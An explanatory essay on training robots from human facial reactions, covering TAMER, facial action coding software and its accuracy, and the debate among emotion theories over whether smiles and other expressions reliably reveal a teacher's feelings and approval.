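# Whether Facial Expressions Reveal a Teacher's Approval: Affect Science and Robot Learning from Faces

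## How a robot can learn from a teacher's face

Learning from facial feedback is a way to train a robot or software agent using the facial reactions of a person watching it work. A camera records the person's face, software converts the facial movements into numbers, and the agent adjusts its behaviour to get more of the reactions that score highly. In the simplest designs, a smile counts in favour of what the agent has just done and a frown counts against it. The person is the agent's teacher, even if they don't intend to teach it anything. The method combines reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, with facial movement coding, a measuring technique from psychology.

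### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, a number it receives after acting. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment on facial reactions that used a robot arm at a table of mixed rubbish beside a recycling bin. The robot's *state* is its present situation, which includes the objects on the table and what the gripper holds. An *action* is something the robot can do in that state, such as dropping a can into the bin. The reward was +2 for recycling a can, −1 for recycling anything else and 0 at all other times. Learning changes the robot's *policy*, which is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

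The arm in that experiment followed movements fixed in advance, but the same scores could train a robot. The robot tries to maximise its total reward over time, usually giving later rewards less weight by multiplying them by, say, 0.9 for each step of delay. If the table holds one can and one glass jar, binning only the can earns 2. Binning the can and then the jar earns 2 − 0.9 = 1.1, and binning the jar first earns −1 + 1.8 = 0.8. The robot does not know these totals at the start, so it tries actions, keeps track of what follows, and shifts its policy towards binning only the can.

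All of this assumes that somebody has written down the reward, which is easy for cans. For a household robot, the right behaviour may be whatever the householder prefers, and no programmer can list that beforehand. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2021) notes that roboticists call this difficulty the "curse of goal specification". One way around it is to let a person judge the robot's behaviour as it happens.

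### TAMER: learning from a person's key presses

The best-known method of this kind is TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Knox and Stone (2009) introduced in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. The teacher watches the agent on a screen and can press one key for good or another for bad. The agent builds a model that predicts what feedback the teacher would give for any action in any state, then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback.

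The robot corrects its model after each key press. Suppose the sorting robot's model predicts 0 for binning a jar, and the teacher presses the bad key, worth −1. The prediction was too high by 1, so if the robot corrects half of each error, the new prediction is −0.5, and a second press lowers it to −0.75. The model still predicts 0 for leaving the jar on the table, so the robot now leaves it there. If the teacher presses nothing, the robot leaves the model unchanged, because the teacher may have looked away or finished training.

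Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, TAMER does not add up future feedback, a difference that matters for learning from faces. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive teacher has already considered an action's consequences before pressing a key, so each press is a complete judgment of what the agent has just done. The program must still work out which actions a press refers to. In one of their tasks, a simulated car acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge each action separately, so the program spread the credit for each press over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier.

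TAMER learns quickly. Nine people trained agents to play the puzzle game Tetris, and after two practice runs their agents cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. The other learning algorithms in Knox and Stone's comparison cleared five lines or fewer by then. The strongest eventually cleared hundreds of thousands, but only after thousands of games. TAMER remains in use. A 2025 robot study, *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, builds on it and traces many later systems for reinforcement learning from human feedback back to such algorithms.

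### From keys to faces

Teachers tend to press keys less as training goes on. Most of the Tetris teachers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar pattern in a much larger group, 561 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum who spent up to 15 minutes training an agent to play a version of Super Mario. The visitors pressed keys far less often after the early stage of training, and Li and colleagues give this decline as their reason for looking at faces.

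Why people stop is less clear. Akalin and Loutfi attribute this to boredom or fatigue, whereas the Tetris teachers told Knox and Stone that they did not think they could train the agent to play any better. The wording of the instructions also affects how often people give feedback. In the first experiment in *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues asked people to press a key if the agent had made a good or bad move, and people pressed often. In the second, they asked people to press only if they felt it was necessary, and the rate fell. Some of these explanations support the use of faces better than others. A tired teacher still has opinions, which a camera might pick up, but a satisfied teacher who has stopped paying attention may have no reaction to record.

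Facial expressions give a robot's designer many more signals than deliberate feedback does. Cui and colleagues filmed at 30 images per second, and their teachers only had to watch. The researchers use the term implicit feedback for reactions that carry information about the agent's behaviour but aren't meant as instructions, and they describe such feedback as available "at no cost to the human". They also expected it to be less informative than deliberate feedback over the same period, and perhaps harder to interpret.

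Facial feedback can be deliberate or implicit. Li and colleagues told some of their museum visitors that happy and sad expressions would help to train the agent, which made those expressions closer to deliberate feedback, like pressing a key. Cui and colleagues told people only that their reactions "are being recorded for research purposes", and tied their pay to the agent's score so that they would care how it did. Both teams could predict feedback or reward from faces better than chance. Implicit feedback can also come from brain activity. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), a simulated robot arm learned to move objects around obstacles using rewards that software decoded from neural signals.

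### The chain from evaluation to reward

When facial feedback works as its designers intend, a can drops into the bin and five things follow.

1. The teacher evaluates the behaviour: binning the can was good.
2. The evaluation gives rise to a feeling, such as satisfaction, or to a social aim, such as encouraging the robot.
3. The feeling or aim moves the face, and the corners of the lips go up.
4. A camera films the movement and software codes it as a smile.
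5. Further software turns the code into a positive reward and assigns it to the action of binning the can.

Any of these links can fail. The teacher may misjudge the behaviour, for instance by mistaking a crushed can for a paper cup and disapproving of a correct move. Knox and colleagues point out that a teacher's assessment depends on their understanding of the task, which may be flawed. At the second link, the evaluation may produce no feeling. Few people are still pleased when the robot handles the twentieth can correctly, even if they approve of it as much as the first.

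At the third link, a pleased teacher may keep a straight face. A smile can also come from something other than pleasure at the robot's work. Cui and colleagues list satisfaction, encouragement, amusement and frustration as possible meanings of a smile.

The fourth link fails when the teacher smiles behind a hand and the software misses the smile. This problem is common. Li and colleagues had to discard the recordings of 31 museum visitors because something covered their faces or they were talking or chewing gum.

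The fifth link can fail even when the first four hold. The teacher smiles at the can, but a second late, when the robot has already picked up the jar, so the software attributes the smile to the jar. People also react before an event they expect, so a fixed correction for delay will not always help.

If each link held nine times out of ten, and the failures were independent of one another, the whole chain would hold about 59% of the time. Learning from many reactions reduces the damage, because random errors tend to average out. Consistent errors remain. If a teacher grins every time the robot drops a jar, the robot will learn to drop jars, and a longer recording will reinforce that behavior.

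Cui and colleagues formalise the problem by giving the teacher a hidden reward function, a private standard for scoring what the robot does. Each possible facial reaction has some probability given that standard and the robot's behaviour. They define the state broadly enough to include everything else about the person and the room that might affect the face. The robot has to reason backwards from the teacher's face to the standard that helped produce it. This is a reverse inference, and its reliability depends on how well the designer knows what else could have produced the same face.

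Cui and colleagues trained a model, called a reaction mapping, to estimate reward directly from recorded facial movements without first identifying an emotion. The designer therefore doesn't have to specify what a smile means. However, the relation between faces and evaluations in the training recordings must still hold for new teachers and tasks.

### Evaluation, emotion and valence

The teacher's evaluation, emotion or valence could each be taken for "what the teacher thinks of the robot". An evaluation is a judgement about something specific, such as the robot's behaviour, and it can involve little feeling. An emotion is an episode such as anger or fear. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a large review of the evidence, concentrates on the six categories that researchers have studied most: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise.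 Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is. *OpenAHBU* (Wu, Huo and colleagues, 2026), which describes a toolkit for analysing faces, notes that software usually reports valence on a scale from −1 to 1.

The robot needs to know how the teacher evaluates its actions. Valence resembles reward, since each is a single number with a plus or minus sign, but it can differ from the teacher's evaluation. If the robot flings a can across the room, the teacher may burst out laughing and still judge the throw a failure, so the valence is positive and the evaluation negative. A teacher with a headache may approve of what the robot does with every can and feel miserable throughout. Emotion categories do not translate directly into evaluations either, because anger may be aimed at the robot or at whoever put the jar among the cans. Emotion theorists also disagree about how much a face reveals about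 the feeling itself.

### Action units and the software that codes them

To discuss that disagreement, we need a way to describe a face without deciding in advance what it expresses. The standard one is the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It breaks visible facial movement into action units, or AUs, each corresponding to the contraction of one muscle or group of muscles. AU1 raises the inner corners of the eyebrows, AU4 lowers the eyebrows, and AU12 pulls up the corners of the lips. Barrett and colleagues stress that the system is purely descriptive. AU12 means that the lip corners rose, and calling the person "happy" is a further inference. A facial configuration is a combination of these movements, described in the same neutral way.

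Human coders train for many weeks, and experts' agreement on individual action units approaches 0.80, where 1 would be perfect. They work through video frame by frame, which is far too slow for a robot that has to learn on the spot, so designers use software. OpenFace is a common choice, and Cui and colleagues used its second version. *OpenFace 3.0* (Hu, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) presents the third. One program finds the face in the image and straightens it, and a second locates landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. A neural network then combines the landmarks with other features of the image to estimate which action units are present, taking into account how the units relate to one another in that face. The software takes 38 milliseconds per frame on an ordinary processor, so it can process about 26 frames per second.

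Researchers usually grade such software by its F1 score, which combines the share of its reported action units that human coders also found with the share of the coders' action units that it reported. A perfect score is 100. Hu and colleagues measured about 60 for their system on two standard sets of laboratory video, DISFA and BP4D, compared with 50 and 53 for OpenFace 2.0.

Scores tend to fall outside the laboratory. Barrett and colleagues report that automated coding agreed with experts more than 90% of the time on well-lit, posed faces seen from the front. In a 2017 competition on images from everyday life, agreement dropped below 83% and F1 below 65. The F1 figure is the more telling of the two, because most action units are absent from most images and a program that reported nothing would often be right. Wu and colleagues tested newer software, including their own OpenAHBU, on six collections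 of faces and obtained these F1 scores:

| Collection | Setting | OpenFace 2.0 | OpenFace 3.0 | OpenAHBU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP4D | laboratory | 69.5 | 27.8 | 67.4 |
| DISFA | laboratory | 48.0 | 73.1 | 73.5 |
| CK+ | laboratory | 22.6 | 23.9 | 30.2 |
| CASME2 | laboratory | 18.9 | 6.5 | 32.1 |
| RAF-AU | everyday life | 40.3 | 58.1 | 76.7 |
| AFFW-AU | everyday life | 32.8 | 40.0 | 52.6 |

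As expected, OpenFace 2.0 does worse on both everyday collections than on BP4D or DISFA. The other results are less consistent. All three programs do poorly on two of the laboratory collections, and OpenAHBU has its best result on everyday images. OpenFace 3.0 scores 27.8 on BP4D, where its own developers had measured about 60. The setting clearly matters, but so do the particular collection and the way the testers ran the software, so a designer cannot tell from a published score how well a program will code the face of a teacher in a kitchen.

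Li and colleagues filmed every visitor's face in the museum, but judged that they could not process expressions accurately enough in real time outside a laboratory. So the agents that visitors trained that day learned only from key presses.

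## Theories of what facial expressions show

Software can detect that a teacher's lip corners rose as the can dropped into the bin. To turn that movement into a reward, a designer has to assume something about why people smile. Psychologists have at least five theories of why they do, which differ on whether feelings cause smiles at all and on how much smiling depends on who is watching.

### Basic emotion theory

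Basic emotion theory is the best known of the five, and the idea that software can read emotions from faces usually rests on a simplified version of it. Paul Ekman is its most influential proponent, and Carroll Izard developed a similar theory at about the same time. In *An Argument for Basic Emotions* (1992), Ekman proposed that people have a small number of separate emotions, which evolved to deal with recurring problems such as immediate danger or the loss of something important. A basic emotion starts quickly and involuntarily, lasts briefly and has its own signal. Ekman thought the evidence for a universal facial expression was strong for anger, fear, enjoyment, sadness and disgust, and weaker for surprise and contempt. Izard also reported an expression of interest, but Ekman doubted that it differed from the face of someone simply looking at something.

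Ekman thought that an emotion could have more than one facial expression. He and Friesen described more than 60 expressions of anger, all with lowered brows, raised upper eyelids and tightened lips. Other movements vary with what provoked the anger and whether the person is controlling or faking it. If enjoyment works the same way, a teacher may have many smiles that share the same core movements.

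Basic emotion theorists explain many of the exceptions with display rules, the social norms about which expressions to show, hide or exaggerate. Their best-known evidence comes from an experiment in which American and Japanese participants watched a disgusting film. The two groups made similar expressions when they watched alone, but different ones when someone else was present. Ekman concluded that the expressions people made alone were biological and that cultural rules had altered the others.

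The psychologist James Russell disputed this conclusion in *Debate* (2015), an exchange with Cordaro, Fridlund and colleagues. Russell accepts that people follow display rules, but points out that nobody had said in advance which rule the Japanese viewers would follow, or shown that the Americans had no such rule. If researchers bring in a display rule whenever the expected face fails to appear, no observation can count against the theory. They can avoid this by naming the rule first, for instance by predicting that teachers will smile more at the sorting robot's mistakes if its builder is in the room.

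According to basic emotion theory, a teacher who enjoys seeing the can go in will smile almost at once, without deciding to, and may do so even when alone. A smile without enjoyment needs another explanation, such as politeness. The robot would therefore learn that something had pleased the teacher, but would still have to work out whether it was the can.

### More emotions and looser links

Ekman's successors have kept his evolutionary approach but changed much of the rest. Keltner, Sauter and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expression*, count more than 20 emotions with distinct expressions, which unfold over time and involve the voice, gaze, posture and touch as well as the face. In one study they describe, people in China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States listened to 22 emotional situations and expressed each emotion however they liked, without words. For every emotion, some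 combination of movements appeared more often than chance in all five countries. People nodded to show interest, and furrowed their brows, narrowed their eyes and tilted their heads to show confusion.

Smiles belong to several of these patterns. In the debate that Cordaro and colleagues published, Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro explain that a proud person smiles with the head back and the body expanded, whereas an embarrassed person gives a controlled smile, lowers the head and looks away. Software that coded only the mouth might confuse the two. The mistake would matter because a teacher might be proud when a robot sorts the cans correctly and embarrassed when it throws a jar at a visitor.

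Keltner and Cordaro also accept that the expected facial movements are correlated only weakly with the feelings people report, and that they vary with the person and the context. They attribute part of the weak correlation to laboratory methods, because people in experiments rarely face anything truly frightening and often report their feelings only after a delay.

The most recent statement of the theory is looser still. In *The expression of awe*, Keltner and Monroy (2026) describe emotions as families of related states with no defining essence, and expect only "some degree" of similarity across cultures. They report that people in the five countries shared 63% of the elements of the awe expression, which included a smile, raised eyebrows and a dropped jaw. But those people were imagining a waterfall, and Keltner and Monroy found little evidence about the faces of people actually in awe.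 Someone asked to show awe may draw on a shared idea of how awe looks, so the 63% may not apply to spontaneous expressions recorded by a camera.

These concessions have not satisfied the theory's opponents. Crivelli and Fridlund argue in *Inside-Out* that the revisions are inconsistent with one another and may have made the theory impossible to test. That seems too strong. If emotional expressions involve the whole body, software that codes the head, gaze and voice as well as the face should predict a teacher's feelings better than software that codes only the face, and a designer could test this.

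### Constructed emotion

Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion holds that emotions have no core expressions. In her view, "anger" names a varied population of episodes, each of which the brain assembles to suit the situation. That situation includes the state of the person's body, the memories that come to mind and the other people present. An angry person may scowl at a stranger, smile at a manager or sit perfectly still at a funeral. On this theory, none of these is a distorted version of a true angry face, and Barrett and colleagues describe such expressions as varying "by design".

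Russell's work, on which Barrett builds, helps explain how this could happen. He breaks an emotion into components, such as how pleasant the person feels, how they judge the situation and what they are doing about it, and asks which of these moves the face. In his example, Sally meets a bear and her eyes widen. Russell guesses that they widen because she is looking for an escape route. If he is right, a person searching hard for lost keys could show the same "fear face" without being afraid, and a frightened person with no reason to look around might not show it. In one experiment, people who watched a clip from a horror film said they felt fear but rarely made the expected face. This fits Russell's account, since the viewers had no need to look for an escape route, although their fear may also have been too mild to show.

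Russell applies the same reasoning to smiles. Field studies led by José-Miguel Fernández-Dols found that intensely happy people, such as athletes who had just won, rarely smiled unless they were interacting with someone. Russell therefore suspects that the interaction, rather than the happiness, produces the smile.

On this view, a designer has to learn what a smile means for a particular teacher in a particular setting, because smiles have no fixed meaning. A weakness of the theory is that if it allows any emotion to go with any face, almost any result will fit it. To make a firm prediction, its supporters have to say which contexts lead to which expressions. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that researchers rarely do this in experiments. Most experiments compare the expected expression with chance, so a poor result for basic emotion theory does not by itself show that Barrett is right.

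### Behavioural ecology

Alan Fridlund worked within basic emotion theory until the early 1990s, when he broke with it. His alternative, the behavioural ecology view, treats human facial displays like animal signals. In *Facial Displays Are Tools for Social Influence*, Crivelli and Fridlund argue that a display is a move in a social interaction and need not express any feeling. A threatening face, for example, warns someone that they may be attacked unless they back down. A smile makes friendly contact more likely, whether or not the person smiling is happy.

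Some of the earliest evidence comes from a study of bowlers, which Young (2018) describes in *A radical new theory proposes that facial expressions are not emotional displays*. The bowlers smiled when they turned round to face their friends, not at the moment of triumph. These events were a few moments apart, so the researchers could see which one the smile followed. A teacher working with the sorting robot might likewise show no expression as the can goes in, then look up at the experimenter and smile.

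One objection is that people also smile when they are alone. Crivelli and Fridlund reply that the audience can be imaginary, or can be an animal, a virtual agent or even an object that the person treats as an agent. Ekman complained that Fridlund used imaginary audiences to dismiss contrary evidence. He also saw no need to choose between the two views, since a smile can both express enjoyment and send a message.

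Ekman's objection to imaginary audiences is much like Russell's to display rules, because a researcher can add either one after seeing the result. A similar remedy is to tell half the teachers that the robot can see them and the other half that it cannot, then compare teachers who are equally pleased. More smiles in the first group would support Fridlund, but not decisively, because Ekman also thought that company could strengthen or weaken an expression. The two theories differ more sharply about a pleased teacher who has no audience, real or imagined, because only Ekman would still expect a smile.

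Behavioural ecology is in one respect encouraging for learning from faces. If teachers smile at a robot to get it to carry on, their smiles are already attempts to influence its behaviour, much like presses of the "good" key. But a teacher may instead be smiling to reassure the experimenter or share a joke with a friend, so the robot has to determine whom the smile is for.

### Appraisal theories

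Appraisal theories explain facial expressions through judgements instead of whole emotions. An appraisal is a quick assessment of what an event means for a person, such as whether it is new, pleasant, or helpful or obstructive to their goals. The psychologist Klaus Scherer proposed that people make these assessments in sequence and that each can move part of the face. Novelty might raise the eyebrows, an obstacle might lower them (AU4), and something pleasant might pull up the lip corners (AU12). An "angry face" would then combine the movements produced by several judgements.

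Appraisal theories, if correct, are the most convenient for a robot's designer, because appraisals are a kind of evaluation. When a jar jams in the mouth of the bin and the teacher frowns, the robot could learn that something is in the way without deciding whether the teacher is angry. It could still pick the wrong obstacle if the teacher is frowning because the gripper blocks the view. The frown may also have nothing to do with an obstacle, since people scowl when they are concentrating, as Barrett and colleagues note.

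Researchers can test these theories by changing one judgement at a time. Suppose a robot bins a can correctly in front of two teachers, one who expected it to succeed and one who expected it to fail. If both are equally pleased, their mouths should move the same way, and only the surprised teacher's eyebrows should go up.

### How people in remote societies read faces

Much of the argument between these theories has been about how observers understand faces. If people everywhere inherit the same expressions, people who have never seen foreign films or photographs should still understand foreigners' expressions.

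Ekman and Friesen tested this in the late 1960s with the Fore, a people of the New Guinea highlands. They told each participant a short story and asked which photographed face matched it, with adults choosing from three photographs. The textbook chapter *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory* reproduces their fear story, in which a wild pig stands in the doorway of a house with no weapons and the person inside is "very afraid". Barrett and colleagues count five samples from remote South Pacific societies that did tasks of this general kind between 1969 and 1975, and all five strongly supported the idea that people match faces to emotions in the same way across cultures.

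Ekman also asked people in New Guinea to show the faces they would make in different situations. The Paul Ekman Group's *UNIVERSAL FACIAL EXPRESSIONS* lists these situations, which included the death of a child, an imminent fight and stepping on a smelly dead pig. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, a 2026 review, reports that Americans who saw the faces were good at recognising the emotions.

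Izard was meanwhile running similar studies in literate societies. Ekman (1993) recalls that the psychologist Silvan Tomkins was advising both men without telling either about the other. Izard found that people in different countries still agreed about most emotions when they described the faces in their own words, so the agreement in early studies did not depend entirely on giving people a fixed list of answers.

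Newer studies have produced less agreement. Carlos Crivelli and his colleagues did long fieldwork in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea and spoke the local language. They found that Trobrianders tended to see a threat in the wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners associate with fear. Crivelli and Fridlund add that Trobriand carvings from more than a century ago show flying witches threatening villagers with the same face.

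The Trobrianders' answers about smiles depended heavily on the question. When Crivelli's team laid out several posed faces and asked who was happy, 58% of participants in one study and everyone in another pointed to the smile. The team later asked islanders to describe photographs of spontaneous Fore expressions in their own words. Only 13% called the smiling person happy, while 44% said the person was laughing or smiling. When given a list of nine answers, 17% chose "happy" and 69% chose "laughing, smiling". The photographs also differed between studies, so the wording of the questions may not explain the whole gap.

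Maria Gendron, working with Barrett, instead asked Himba participants in Namibia to sort photographs into piles of faces that belonged together. The piles did not match the Western emotion categories. Participants tended to describe the faces as actions, such as "looking", rather than states of mind.

Gendron's team then studied the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, who heard a story and picked a face to match it. They did better than chance when one face was pleasant and the other unpleasant. Of 27 participants who had little contact with other cultures, only 12 reliably matched the gasping face to a story about fear. When the Hadza labelled faces in their own words, 44% called the smiling face happy and 65% called the scowling face angry, but they often called frowning, gasping and nose-wrinkling faces angry too.

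Smiles are easier to identify in most of these studies because happiness is usually the only pleasant emotion among the choices. A participant can pick out the happy face just by telling pleasant from unpleasant. This is a problem for Ekman, who needs people to recognise happiness in particular, but less so for a robot's designer, who mainly wants to know whether a reaction was good or bad.

### What forced choice and free sorting can refute

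Each side has criticised the other's methods. In a forced-choice task, participants pick from answers the researcher supplies, which can create agreement. People shown a scowl and only six emotions to choose from will probably say "angry", but Barrett and colleagues report that they readily call the same face "determined" or "puzzled" when a matching story is available. The emotion words may also teach people which face the researcher has in mind. Open questions do not always solve this. Richard Sorenson, who worked with Ekman in New Guinea, wrote that when participants said something like "she is just looking", the researchers asked them for a feeling word instead.

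Free sorting has the opposite fault, as Byrnes argues in *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*. A failure to sort faces by emotion does not show that faces and emotions are unrelated, because the participants may have thought that some other feature was a more natural way to divide the stack. Byrnes separates two extreme claims: that facial expressions are purely local conventions, and that each emotion corresponds perfectly to one expression. Ekman's story task can refute the first, since it only has to show that the link between faces and situations is better than chance, and Gendron's sorting task can refute the second, since it only has to show that the link is imperfect. Both sides can therefore claim to have won.

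Byrnes is right that free sorting cannot refute a statistical link between people's faces and their feelings. The task shows which categories people use without prompting, but it doesn't measure the feelings of the people in the photographs. People who sort photographs by whether the mouth is open may still smile more when they are pleased.

The same point limits forced-choice studies, however. If observers in ten countries match smiles to happiness, they share a belief about smiles, and the belief could be wrong or exaggerated. A shared belief also doesn't have to be innate. Crivelli and Fridlund suggest that parents in probably every culture tickle their babies to make them laugh, so each society could learn independently to connect smiling with play. They also question how much agreement there is. Researchers described overall matching scores of roughly 50% in the early studies as proof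 of universality, although right-handedness is not called universal even though 90% of people are right-handed.

Free sorting provides some evidence against the claim that each basic emotion has a signal that people everywhere recognise. If a signal evolved to be read, observers might be expected to notice it without prompting. The evidence is indirect, because noticing an expression in a photograph differs from responding to it in life. Adams and Weisbuch (2026), in *A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research*, point out that theories of expression are largely about how observers behave, but researchers mostly test them by asking for verbal labels.

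The two sides' views are closer than their methods suggest. Barrett and colleagues agree that people smile when happy, and scowl when angry, more often than expected by chance, and Keltner and Cordaro agree that the link is weak and varies with context. They still disagree about why the link exists and how far it holds from one setting to another. To settle this, researchers have to record the faces of people whose feelings, judgements and audiences they know.

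| Theory | What a smile after a robot's action would mean | What would count against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Basic emotion theory | The teacher enjoyed something, unless a display rule called for a smile. | People who enjoy an event, and have no reason to hide it, often keep a straight face. |
| Later basic emotion theory | The teacher probably feels one of several emotions, and the head, gaze and voice help to show which. | Adding the head, gaze and voice does not improve predictions of what people feel. |
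| Constructed emotion | The meaning depends on the teacher and the setting. | The same smile goes with the same emotion in most people and settings, and rarely appears without it. |
| Behavioural ecology | The teacher is trying to influence someone, perhaps by encouraging the robot or sharing the moment with an onlooker. | Equally pleased people smile just as much without an audience, real or imagined, as with one. |
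| Appraisal theories | The teacher judged something to be pleasant or helpful. | Changing that judgement, and nothing else, leaves the lip corners where they were. |

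## How often feelings produce the expected expression

The Fore, the Himba and the Hadza were interpreting photographs of other people's faces, so their answers cannot show how often a pleased person smiles. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, separate three questions that researchers often confuse:

- How do feelings change a person's face?
- How accurately can an observer tell what that person feels?
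- How do observers respond to a face, whatever its owner feels?

A robot's designer needs to know how often a pleased teacher smiles, and whether software can tell a pleased teacher from a displeased one. Observers' responses to a face are a separate matter, because an inaccurate impression can still influence people. For example, Dawel and colleagues note that people's impressions of who looks trustworthy affect how they vote and how they sentence criminals, but are not very accurate.

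### Why posed photographs cannot answer the question

Most of the standard photographs in this field show posed faces. Four sources supplied the pictures for two-thirds of the face perception studies in psychology and neuroscience between 2000 and 2020. For some of these pictures, the photographer told people which parts of the face to move without mentioning an emotion. The instructions for disgust began "Wrinkle your nose, let your lips part. Pull your lower lip down." The person in the picture was following instructions and not feeling disgust, so observers can agree that a face shows disgust when there was none to detect, just as they agree about emoticons.

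Posed expressions also use different nerve pathways from spontaneous ones. Some patients with neurological damage can smile when a doctor asks them to, but not when something pleasant happens, and others have the opposite problem. Most people's expressions involve both pathways, so a teacher's smile at a robot may be partly spontaneous and partly deliberate.

Many of the standard photographs don't look sincere. Dawel and colleagues had 16 people rate each picture from −7 (completely fake) to +7 (completely genuine). On average across four collections, 72% of the disgusted faces, 68% of the angry ones and 60% of the fearful ones scored below zero, compared with only 7% of the happy ones. One collection's happy faces came from real interactions with the photographer, but most of the others were posed. People can easily smile on purpose, and observers often can't tell that the smile is deliberate.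 A robot that learns from observers' labels may therefore miss the difference too.

Switching from posed to spontaneous faces can reverse a result. In an experiment from the 1970s, observers judged from a person's face whether that person expected an electric shock. Observers with paranoid schizophrenia did worse than other observers when the faces were posed, and better when they were spontaneous.

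### What the meta-analyses found

Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, combined the results of studies that measured both feelings and faces, for happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. They ran three meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of many studies, and obtained these averages:

| What they measured | Average | What it means |
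|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence of an emotion with the full expected expression | .13 | The complete configuration appeared in about 13% of cases. |
| Co-occurrence of an emotion with the full or partial expression | .23 | At least part of the configuration appeared in about 23% of cases. |
| Correlation between the intensity of the emotion and of the expression | .30 | People who felt more tended to show more, but there were many exceptions. |

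A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the two things are unrelated. The first two averages are proportions, and they leave out how often the same expression appears without the emotion, which matters just as much when inferring a feeling from a face. Both co-occurrence and correlation were highest for disgust and lowest for surprise. The results also differed between samples, so the averages may not hold in a particular setting, such as a person watching a robot sort rubbish.

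Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions "do not reliably co-occur with their predicted facial signal". Two years earlier, Barrett and colleagues had similarly concluded that the expected expressions are not reliable enough to identify a person's emotion.

### The dispute over amusement and repeated measurements

Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same results. They calculated that the association between emotions and the predicted expressions was up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76% of the effects in earlier meta-analyses of personality and social psychology. In their view, Durán and Fernández-Dols had understated the association by leaving studies of amusement out of their main analysis of happiness and by excluding within-person designs.

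A within-person study follows the same person through many moments to test whether they smile more when they feel happier. A between-person study tests whether happier people smile more than less happy people. The two can give different answers. For example, one teacher might grin at everything and another barely move their face, but both might smile a little more when the robot bins a can than when it bins a jar, because the can pleases them more. The teacher who smiles more may still not be the happier of the two. A robot that learns from a single teacher needs the within-person answer.

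Reisenzein, Studtmann and Horstmann (2013), in *Coherence between emotion and facial expression*, also regard within-person correlations as the most informative. They reviewed laboratory experiments on adults and some older children, and their figures show how much depends on amusement:

| Feeling | Share of people who showed at least part of the expected expression | Within-person correlation |
|---|---|---|
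| Amusement | 57–100% | .56 to .73 |
| Other pleasant feelings | not reported | .04 to .36 |
| Surprise | usually under 40%, at most 53% | .46 |
| Disgust | 11–37%, or up to 79% if lowered brows count | .04 to .35 |
| Sadness | not reported | .10 to .74 |
| Anger | 4% | .19 |
| Fear | 6–33% | .06 to .11 |

The lowest figure for amusement comes from single jokes, which made 57% of people smile, and the highest from an experimenter's clowning, which made everyone smile. The other pleasant feelings were mostly responses to pictures, sounds, words or imagined scenes. Many of those studies used electrodes on the cheek instead of a camera. The evidence for anger is especially thin, since each of its two figures comes from one study.

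Witkower and colleagues are right that including amusement would raise the average for happiness. Within-person designs would raise it less, because the correlations for other pleasant feelings are low even within one person. A designer also has reason to treat amusement separately, because a teacher is rarely amused when a robot sorts a can correctly. The teacher's pleasure is more likely to resemble the mild feelings in the second row.

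### Predicting a single moment

The two sides use "reliably" differently. Witkower and colleagues mean that the association is real and of a good size. Durán and Fernández-Dols ask whether an emotion can be counted on to produce its expression. A correlation of .30 is compatible with both conclusions.

Suppose a teacher's pleasure and smiling both vary around their usual levels in a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.30. When the teacher is more pleased than usual, the chance that they also smile more than usual is ½ + arcsin(0.30)/π, or about 60%, compared with 50% if pleasure and smiling were unrelated. A robot that inferred more pleasure than usual whenever the teacher smiled more than usual would be wrong about 40% of the time.

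The robot would do better if it saw the teacher react to the same kind of action repeatedly. With 25 reactions and independent errors, its majority guess would be right about 85% of the time.

A correlation of .30 can satisfy a social psychologist who wants to know whether emotions affect faces at all, but a robot's designer has to ask how many reactions the robot will see and how much harm a wrong guess would do.

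### Errors in measuring the feeling

Part of the weakness may come from measuring feelings badly. Researchers usually ask people how they feel, but Dawel and colleagues note that such reports are often biased and that some people may lack insight into their own emotions. Random errors in these reports pull a correlation towards zero. To correct for random error, statisticians multiply together the shares of variation that are real in each measure, then divide the observed correlation by the square root of the result. If 50% of the variation in people's reports and 80% of the variation in the facial coding were real, the observed .30 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.30/√(0.5 × 0.8), or about .47. The teacher in the earlier example would then smile more than usual in about 66% of their more pleased moments, so a robot would still misread about a third of them.

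Researchers can avoid self-reports by assuming that a sad film makes people sad, although people react differently to the same film. Babies cannot report their feelings, so researchers have to make this kind of assumption about them. *The emotion–facial expression link* (Tcherkassof and Dupré, 2020) describes an experiment in which researchers tickled four-month-olds, gave them something sour, surprised them with a jack-in-the-box, held their arms still and had a masked stranger approach. More babies made positive than negative expressions in every situation except the sour taste. Display rules can hardly explain this, since babies that young have not learned any. However, the researchers could not check whether the babies felt the expected emotions, for example whether they minded having their arms held.

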